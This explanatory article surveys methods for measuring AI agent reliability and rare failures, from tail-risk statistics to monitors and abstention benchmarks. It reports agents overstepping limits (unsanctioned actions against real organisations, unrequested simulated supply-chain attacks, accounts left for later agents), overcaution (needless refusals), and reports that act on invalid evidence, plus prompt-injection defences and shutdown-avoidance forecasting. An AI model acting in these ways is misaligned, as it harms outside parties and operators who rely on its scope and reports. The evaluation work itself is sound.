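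On APEX-Agents, the same model lost 41 points, but only ten perturbed runs went from success to failure. Those ten account for at most about 3 points, so the rest of the drop must come from lost partial credit or from runs not included in that count.

APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so for the tasks with altered context, a language model invented a conversation and then altered it. The right control is the same task with the invented conversation intact. Comparing with the original task, which had no conversation, would mix the effect of the alteration with the effect of adding a conversation.

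### The Princeton tests of wording, faults and formats

Five unchanged runs of each task gave Rabanser and colleagues a firmer baseline than AgentPerturb's single run. They tested three kinds of perturbation:

- Rewording: GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept up the style for the rest of the conversation.
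- Tool faults: each call had a 20% chance of a fault. Most faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, and a tenth were incomplete, malformed or empty responses.
- Changed formats: on τ-bench, for example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", times switched to the 12-hour clock, and the software put each response inside an extra layer of data.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and formats, so these two tests hardly distinguished them. Rewording distinguished them much better, particularly on GAIA, where several models' scores fell sharply. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread instruction matters less on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search.

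The paper calls it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but not with superficial changes of wording. Part of the reason may be that agents rarely see the technical failures. In the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a faulty call up to three times before showing the agent an error, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success in turn. With faults in 20% of calls, an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). A run with ten calls therefore has a 19% chance of showing the agent at least one error, whereas every reworded run has a reworded instruction.

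Most of the faults were also easy to notice, such as timeouts. Damaged or empty data, which is harder to notice, reached the agent on only about 0.2% of calls. Xu and colleagues provide limited evidence that errors that are harder to notice do more harm. When they gave Hunyuan-3-High false tool descriptions, it lost a net four successes in 19 runs. It lost one in 23 runs when they added a fake tool, and one in 19 when they removed a tool. They point out that a false description causes no error message, which is a plausible explanation, but there are too few runs to establish the difference.

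*ToolRobustBench* (2026) provides stronger evidence that tools can be a serious weakness. Agents that did well under normal conditions often failed on its 15,456 perturbed tasks, especially when the benchmark changed what a tool returned. It also found that how well an agent handles two perturbations together can't be inferred from its result on the more damaging one alone. The tests used simulated local tools, which don't reproduce everything live services do.

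The high Princeton scores therefore show that the models tolerate occasional, mostly obvious faults. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover only some of the conditions agents encounter in use, and call for benchmarks with a wider range. If every agent scores near the maximum, an evaluator can raise the share of faults that reach the agent, or make them harder to notice, until scores begin to fall. Reporting the score at each fault rate shows how much disruption each agent can tolerate.

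## Measuring the worst runs and estimating rare failures

To measure how bad the worst runs are, an evaluator needs to score outcomes on a scale rather than as pass or fail. Money is the most convenient scale when each run makes a profit or a loss, as in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Otherwise the evaluator can count damaged records or hours of repair work or, if neither is possible, weight failures by severity.

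Suppose two imaginary agents buy and resell goods, and each completes 20 runs.

| | Steady agent | Risky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Results | $1,000 in all 20 runs | $1,200 in 18 runs, −$800 in two |
| Mean | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Minimum | $1,000 | −$800 |
| 10% quantile | $1,000 | −$800 |
| 20% quantile | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Worst-10% CVaR | $1,000 | −$800 |
| Worst-20% CVaR | $1,000 | $200 |

The minimum is the worst result in the sample. The 10% quantile, known in finance as the value at risk, is the lowest value that at least 10% of runs fall at or below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst runs, so in a sample of 20, the worst-10% figure averages two runs and the worst-20% figure four.

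A quantile depends only on the result at the cut-off, not on how bad the results below it are. The risky agent has a better 20% quantile than the steady one, and still would if each loss were $80,000. Its worst-20% CVaR, however, would drop from $200 to −$39,400.

CVaR needs some care when many runs have the same result. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define it as the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. For the risky agent at 15%, the quantile is $1,200, every run is at or below it, and the definition gives $1,000. The worst three runs actually average −$133. The paper also gives a second formula, which handles ties correctly:

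CVaR = the highest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (average shortfall below t) / (worst fraction)

With t at $1,200, the average shortfall is $200 (a $2,000 shortfall in a tenth of runs), and 1,200 − 200/0.15 is −$133.

The probability of ruin is the chance that losses will at some point exhaust the operator's reserves. It depends on the agent, the size of the reserves and the order of the runs. Suppose the risky agent has an independent 10% chance of losing $800 on each run, and the operator has to close once the balance goes below zero. With $700 in reserve, a loss on the first run is enough, so the probability of ruin is just over 10%. With $2,000, ruin takes at least three losses close together, and the probability is about 0.1%. If the losses share a cause, such as a supplier's website that changed overnight, the probability of ruin with $2,000 is much higher than 0.1%.

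### What a small sample misses

If the risky agent's true failure rate is 10%, five runs will include no failures 59% of the time. In those cases, the agent will average $1,200 and beat the steady one. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

More runs can lower the observed minimum but never raise it. If an agent's profits follow a normal distribution with a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $100, its worst result will average about $884 in five runs, $813 in 20 and $676 in 1,000. Comparing the minimum from 100 runs of one agent with the minimum from 20 runs of another therefore penalises the agent that was tested more.

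CVaR at a fixed fraction avoids most of this problem because its true value doesn't depend on the number of runs. Estimates from small samples still tend to be too optimistic. The risky agent's true worst-10% CVaR is −$800, but a 20-run test has a 12% chance of containing no losses, which gives an estimate of $1,200, and a 27% chance of containing exactly one, which gives $200. Averaged over many such tests, the estimate is about −$290. Reports of CVaR should therefore include the number of runs in the tail, which is only two here.

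### Variance counts good surprises as risk

Some evaluators measure risk by the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. A hypothetical third agent earns $800 in 18 runs and $2,800 in two. Its mean is $1,000 and its standard deviation is $600, both the same as the risky agent's. But its worst-10% CVaR is $800, because its two outliers are both high. Variance is useful for calculating error bars, but it treats results far above the mean the same as results equally far below it.

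CVaR is most useful when it changes a decision, which it doesn't always do. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) calculated it for eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using single responses rather than agent runs. Three language models judged each response for problems such as bias and misinformation, and a formula combined their judgements into a harm score. The worst 5% of prompts for each model, about 45, determined its CVaR.

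Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 to 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 to 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide worst-case behaviour. But on these prompts, the two measures rank the eleven models in the same order except for this pair, and they warn that their confidence intervals can't separate some closely ranked models.

The scale of the harm score also affects how different the models' tails look. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten of the eleven models had a CVaR between 0.96 and 1. On the paper's preferred logarithmic scale, the same ten ranged from 3.5 to 8.4. An evaluator who measures harm in dollars or hours doesn't have to choose a scale.

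### Finding the cases that a change made worse

An update to an agent can hurt some users without changing its CVaR. Suppose an airline's old agent overcharges five customers in 100 by $60, and the new one overcharges five different customers by the same amount. Both versions have a worst-5% CVaR of −$60. An evaluator can detect the harm with the CVaR of paired differences, which is computed by subtracting the old result from the new one for each customer and averaging the worst 5% of the differences. Here that average is −$60, because five customers are each $60 worse off with the new agent.

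Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, used this measure to select short programs that Claude Opus 5 had written. In one test, the programs chose which requests to admit to a GPU batch with limited space. The existing program admitted requests in order of arrival. The researchers ran the existing and new programs on the same streams of real requests, because a poor result may only mean that a stream was difficult.

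| What the search rewarded | Average improvement | Streams made worse | Average change on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Mean difference, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| CVaR of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

Programs selected for mean performance rejected low-value requests to save space for better ones. That worked on long streams, but short streams often ended before the better requests arrived. Adding difficult streams to the search didn't help, because gains on other streams could still offset a large loss on one. Selecting by CVaR eliminated nearly all the losses but also more than half of the average gain.

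The worst 5% of differences can't average better than the whole, so if they are improvements on average, the overall average must be an improvement too. Karimi and colleagues therefore calculate a 99% confidence bound on this worst-5% average (the CVaR) from fresh data and certify a program only if the bound shows an improvement. In tests on seven problems, 24 of 35 searches produced a program that passed.

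This method needs an extra control when used on agents because their results vary from run to run. Suppose the evaluator compares the risky agent with itself. In 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1), the first run succeeds and the second fails, a difference of −$2,000. The worst-5% CVaR of paired differences is therefore −$2,000, even though the agent is the same. The evaluator should first compute this CVaR for two sets of runs of the old agent, then check whether comparing the new agent with the old one gives a worse result.

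### Tail-risk curves for agent workflows

A curve can show the whole tail at once, which avoids having to choose a cutoff such as 5% or 10%. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents such curves for agents under direct prompt injection, an attack that adds malicious instructions to the user's request. A scorer gave each step the agent took a risk cost. For each small probability, the curve shows the cost that a step exceeds with that probability. If the curve rises steeply at its left end, a few steps have very high risk costs.

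The study used the curves to test a defence called TAS. When the agent proposes an action, TAS samples 200 possible outputs, estimates the cost of each, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If that average exceeds what remains of the run's cost budget, TAS rejects the action. The curves for TAS stayed well below those for the alternatives on all four models tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

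The main weakness of this evidence is the scorer, which combines hand-written rules with a rating from another model, GPT-5 mini. TAS appears to use the same scorer to decide what to block. If so, TAS would have a low curve even if the scores had little to do with real harm, because it removes high-scoring steps.

The attack success rate is a more independent check. TAS lowered the average success rate of direct prompt injection from 76.9% without a defence to 45.2%. The low curves don't show that nearly half of these attacks still succeeded.

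Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of scorer errors. They changed 10% of the scores at random, and the attack success rate rose by less than half a percentage point. (The paper's text and table give different starting rates.) Random errors largely cancel out over 200 samples, but more samples won't help if the scorer consistently underrates one kind of harm.

The paper reports a false positive rate of 36.68% and a false negative rate of 3.93% for TAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. These figures seem to measure the agent's performance rather than the scorer's accuracy, because the first is exactly 100% minus the agent's task success rate and the second is exactly the attack success rate. The same table lists a "false positive rate" of 43.26% for an agent with no defence, which can't flag anything. To check the scorer itself, people would have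 to label a sample of steps without seeing the scores.

Scoring individual steps can also hide harm that accumulates. An agent that leaks one customer's record at each of 50 steps may never take a step that is very harmful on its own. Adding up the harm within each run before drawing the curve is a better way to judge an agent.

### The rule of three

All of these measures need some bad outcomes in the sample. When there are none, the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit for the failure rate.

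If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. A bound of one failure in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 clean runs. With 20 clean runs, the bound is about 15% (14% by the exact formula), so the agent could still be worse than the risky agent above.

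The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower or even zero. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about one in 630. If the developer fixes the cause and wants to claim one in 1,000 for the new version, they have to start counting runs from zero again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

People most often misuse the rule by counting dependent runs as independent. The Princeton study ran each of its 26 airline tasks five times. If an agent either always or never causes damage on a given task, 130 clean runs would provide only 26 independent observations, and the bound would be about 11%, rather than the 2.3% that 130 independent runs would give.

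Unrepresentative tasks are harder to correct for, because the bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If a kind of request makes up 1% of real use but none of the test, the agent could fail on it every time and still pass a million test runs.

The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × s). Khurdi's checker, for example, caught 20 of 39 damaging runs on one task. With a grader that catches that share, bounding the failure rate at one in 1,000 would take nearly 6,000 clean runs.

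### Unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, stopped a cybersecurity evaluation after detecting unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were comparable and independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

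The runs were not comparable because they covered seven models. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to about 7% |

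The overall rate of 8.2% therefore doesn't describe any of the models, and would have been different if AISI had run Mythos 5 more or fewer times.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. Ten runs may therefore contain only a few separate events, and the intervals are too narrow.

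The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

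A second AISI test took place entirely in simulation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The precision of these rates depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the rates would correspond to 14 and 3 runs with attacks, with 95% intervals of 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%.

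OpenAI's own test, which measured whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible, ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol had 73.

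These results can all be correct. Astra may stay within scope in most situations but exceed it more often in the one AISI created. A rate from one of these tests is useful to an operator only if the test resembles the planned use. Even if the observed rate is 0%, the true rate may be higher. With 100 cases, the rule of three would put its 95% upper bound at about 3%.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

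The rule of three treats every clean run alike, even though some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those differences to forecast failures that haven't appeared in testing.

The starting point is the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers that query. If a model complies with a harmful request once in every 1,000 answers, the elicitation probability of compliance is 0.1%, and a test with one answer per query will probably miss it.

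The next step is to measure how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest probability is 0.1% (10⁻³) and the highest is 1% (10⁻²). Then roughly one query in 100 reaches 10⁻³, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻². Going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2.

The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces the exponent by the same proportion. The worst of 10,000 queries would have an exponent of 1.33, or a probability of about 5%. The worst of 100,000 would have an exponent of 0.89, or about 13%.

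The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

If S is the share of queries with a higher score, a Gumbel tail means that ln S is approximately a straight line:

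ln S = a × score + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to points. The worst of n queries is roughly a one-in-n event, so they set S to 1/n and solve:

forecast score = −(ln n + b) / a

(In the paper, this formula has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the previous formula.) The last step converts the score back into a probability.

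The forecast also gives an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce the behaviour. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.03% chance of producing it, the aggregate risk is 95%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. Most tests measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any answers.

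The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, most were fairly good, but the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

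One reason is that the fit uses only ten points. In the example above, if the highest probability in the sample had been 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 29% instead of 13%. A fit to ten points is steadier than a fit to two, but it still depends on which queries happened to be sampled. When Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a danger threshold, averaging the forecasts from many different samples halved the error. A developer with a single sample can refit the line to random subsets of it to see how much the forecast varies, though this can't reveal kinds of query that the sample lacks.

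The study also forecast "misaligned actions", such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Under different instructions about its role, the model answered multiple-choice questions about what it would do. The average error in the forecast probability was 5 percentage points, or 14 when no answer in the sample had exceeded 50%. Jones and colleagues caution that these answers may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that take real actions over many steps.

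### Why the forecast can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a case where the method consistently underestimated the risk. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

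Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise from the small sample. The method estimates how rare each of the ten highest scores is, and on a logarithmic scale these scores are usually rarer than estimated. This pushes the forecast up, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low.

The other parts depend on the model. If the tail isn't a straight line on this scale, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The sample may also lack a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that defeats the LLM's safeguards. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, but a million prompts in use will include about 20. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low. A better formula can't fix this if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the unusual ones.

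Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the formula. They fine-tune it so that forecasts from small samples match the worst results in a much larger set. In a game where a language model has to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to reduce risk lowered the error by a factor of less than six.

They also trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve the agent's performance did about as well. They believe this was the first use of the forecasting method outside language-model behaviour. A grid with traps is a useful first test of an agent that acts over several steps, but it is much simpler than an office network or a customer database.

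The number of runs required is a major obstacle to using the forecast on LLM agents. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a known text directly, but an agent can delete a database through thousands of different sequences of actions, so the elicitation probability of a deletion has to be estimated from repeated runs. Measuring probabilities near 0.1% takes thousands of runs per task, so a test of 1,000 tasks would need millions. Stopping early on tasks that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest for single queries, would reduce that number, but many runs would still be needed.

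### Making rare failures more common in the test

Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by testing a modified model that fails more often. The evaluator weights each failed run by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. If the modified model fails in 10% of runs and every failed run has a weight of 0.0001, the estimated failure rate of the original model is one in 100,000.

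The estimate can go badly wrong if the modified model rarely fails in the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), motivated by agents that work for long periods without supervision, explains that a few runs can then have enormous weights, or the estimate can collapse. Long runs make the weights hard to control. If the modified model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole run becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

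Another approach, called splitting, divides a rare failure into stages. Suppose an agent opens the production database in one run out of 100, and deletes data in one out of 50 of those runs. The overall failure rate is one in 5,000. An evaluator could run the agent 1,000 times, save the state when it opens the database in roughly ten of those runs, and continue from each saved state 50 times. This would produce about ten deletions from 1,500 runs and continuations, whereas 1,500 ordinary runs would probably produce none. The estimate depends heavily on those ten saved states, and it misses any deletion that happens without the agent first opening the database.

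*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events from a model's internal activations, which requires access to the model itself. Its estimates could be used as the elicitation probabilities in Jones and colleagues' method.

Sometimes the aim is only to find failures so that developers can fix them. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, separate estimating how often a rare event occurs from exploring what it looks like. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explores failures by directing extra runs to prompts that passed a brief test but seem likely to have failures that the test missed. The failure rate in those extra runs is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the method selects prompts that seem likely to fail.

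Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. An evaluator who uses importance sampling or splitting on an agent therefore needs a simulated environment with no access to real systems.

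## Testing whether agents foresee, avoid and recover from failures

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and rebook on a later flight, but the later flight is full. A good agent might recognise that the request will probably fail, then check for seats and consult the passenger before cancelling anything. If it has already cancelled, it might get the old seat back. Foreseeing failure, stopping or asking instead of acting, and recovering after an error are separate abilities, but a success rate combines them. An agent can have one without the others, for example by reporting low confidence in a plan but carrying it out anyway.

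### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Princeton measures this by sorting tasks into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap in each bin:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin × |success rate − average confidence|)

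Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose Agent B, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, always reports 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. Now suppose Agent A reports 96% confidence on the eight tasks it always passes and 91% on the two it always fails. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is 0.15 because its average confidence is 95% and its success rate is 80%.

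A risk-coverage curve shows what would happen if an operator used these ratings to let the agent keep the tasks it was most confident about and gave the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of tasks the agent keeps, and risk is its failure rate on them. Agent A's risk is zero up to 80% coverage, whereas Agent B's is 20% at any coverage. An operator who has seen Agent A's past results can correct for its overconfidence by treating any rating below 95% as a warning, but no threshold would help with Agent B.

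Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

Better calibration can be a side effect of higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.35 if it succeeds 60% of the time, but only 0.15 if it succeeds 80% of the time. In both cases, its ratings don't distinguish successes from failures. Princeton's overall predictability score, which is 1 minus the Brier score, can also rise just because accuracy does. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task and always reports it correctly, the score is 0.84 when that chance is 80% and 0.95 when it is 95%.

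The Princeton team also asked for the ratings after each run. These ratings can help an operator decide which finished work to check, but they come too late to prevent a wrong refund.

### Predicting failure during a run

A monitor that predicts failure while an agent is still working could stop the run before it fails. Researchers have reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for such monitors, usually after pooling runs from many tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a predictor can reach this range without using any data from the run.

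Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. A predictor labels every run of an easy task "low risk" and every run of a hard task "high risk". To find its AUROC, pick a failed run and a successful run at random:

- The failure comes from a hard task and the success from an easy one in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), and the predictor ranks these correctly.
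- Both runs have the same label in 18% of pairs, which count as half.
- The failure comes from an easy task and the success from a hard one in 1% of pairs, and the predictor ranks these wrongly.

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But every run of the same task gets the same label, so the AUROC within each task is 0.50. The predictor can help an operator choose tasks, but it can't identify which run to stop.

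Pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs are of the same task. On one set of 500 tasks with ten runs each, w was only 0.07%. A monitor that ranked every same-task pair correctly and the rest at random would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.5003, almost the same as guessing, even though it would be ideal for stopping runs.

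Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed repeated runs from four public collections. The largest has 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, and the second largest has 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder, all on programming tasks. They calculated within-task AUROC by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. The table includes two monitors from other researchers, Automata and EarlyEval.

| Predictor | Agent's model | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
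|---|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate on the task | Llama 3 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | Llama 3 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | Llama 3 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns of the run | Qwen3-Coder | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Automata, after one turn | Llama 3 | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, before the run starts | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

The team also tried to predict failure from two other models' internal activations. Average within-task AUROC was about 0.51 for both. For one of the models, there was enough data to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

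Outcomes were easier to predict later in a run and for weaker models. In a collection covering 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These individual figures are imprecise because the collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 60 per model, but the decline from weaker to stronger models is statistically significant.

Some monitors' scores depend partly on information that wouldn't be available in use. If an evaluator tests a monitor when each run is 25% complete, the amount of text so far indicates the run's total length, which is related to failure. Automata scored 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns at a similar depth.

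### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

The researchers then replayed recorded runs to see how many tasks an agent could solve with a limited number of tokens. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 162 when a program, starting from another model's results, favoured tasks that seemed likely to succeed with few tokens. Using the exact success rates would have raised this to 173.

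Stopping unpromising runs was much less useful. On a different model, this approach solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, and combining the two brought no improvement. With simulated monitors, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run.

Counting solved tasks rewards a program for skipping hard tasks, but an operator may not be able to skip them. The thresholds also apply only to saving tokens. An operator might accept many false alarms to prevent the deletion of a database, so a monitor that scores well below 0.84 could be worth having. A monitor that scores 0.50 would still be useless for deciding which run of a task to stop.

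Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend reporting the pooled AUROC with the within-task AUROC, the gap between the two, and the same-task share w. They also advise testing monitors only on information available during the run, and comparing any policy for stopping runs with one that chooses tasks on the same budget.

### When declining makes an agent look safe

An agent can avoid every harmful failure by refusing every request. Suppose three agents receive the same 100 requests and should complete 90 of them and decline the other 10.

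| | Rarely declines | Often declines | Declines selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes correctly | 84 | 40 | 78 |
| Declines correctly | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Declines needlessly | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Fails harmlessly | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Fails harmfully | 8 | 0 | 2 |

All five rows are necessary. Reporting only harmful failures would favour the agent that often declines, although it leaves 50 routine jobs for someone else. The other two agents both have 86 correct outcomes, so reporting only that count would hide the fact that one has eight harmful failures and the other has two.

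With the full counts, an operator can assign their own values to each outcome. If a correct outcome scores 1 and a needless refusal or harmless failure scores 0, the selective agent is better as long as the penalty for a harmful failure is below 18, and the agent that often declines is better above that.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a record that contradicts another, so the agent should act on one and decline or ask a question on the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0%, and guessing scores at most 25%.

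The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. The scores look low because both answers must be correct; an agent with an independent 77% chance of being right on each version would score about 59%. Each model attempted each task once, so the scores also include run-to-run noise. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at declining them.

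For tasks that change something, the grader checks both the tool calls and the agent's final message. This catches agents that act first and decline afterwards. In one case, an agent cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, then told the user it couldn't continue. For the half of the tasks where the user only asks for information, the grade depends entirely on a language-model judge, GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested.

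### DMAIC-Bench: continuing after a failed check

Sometimes an agent must do part of a task before it can tell that it should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) tests this with 97 tasks based mainly on industrial quality control. (DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a quality-improvement project.) For example, before analysing measurements of a part, the agent should check the gauge that produced them. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, the measurements aren't reliable enough to analyse, and the agent should stop and report the problem.

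The benchmark pairs datasets at the same point in a project, so that the check passes with one and fails with the other. Across 13 models, agents took the right path 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

In 272 of the decisions where a check had failed, the agent reported the check's result correctly, but it then stopped or changed course correctly in only 71 of them (26%).

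The scoring is strict, because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent's report ignores the result. Peng and colleagues therefore had quality-control experts read a sample of reports from 11 agents. The experts estimated that reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). In this sample, agents continued correctly more often than they stopped correctly, by 73 points under the automatic scoring and 25 points under the experts' judgement. The smaller gap is a better guide to how often the reports would mislead a reader.

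Telling agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the project helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped and fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. Continuing was correct in 248 of the benchmark's decisions and stopping in 52, so Astra made about 29 more correct stops but about 37 fewer correct continuations. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to continue wrongly than to stop wrongly.

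In a follow-up on 32 tasks, the team instead told the models that an analysis must not run if its precondition has failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on stopping rose from 19% to 44%, with almost no loss on continuing. Astra's accuracy on continuing fell from 81% to 40%, and its gain on stopping was small enough to be due to chance. An operator would have to test such an instruction on the model they plan to use.

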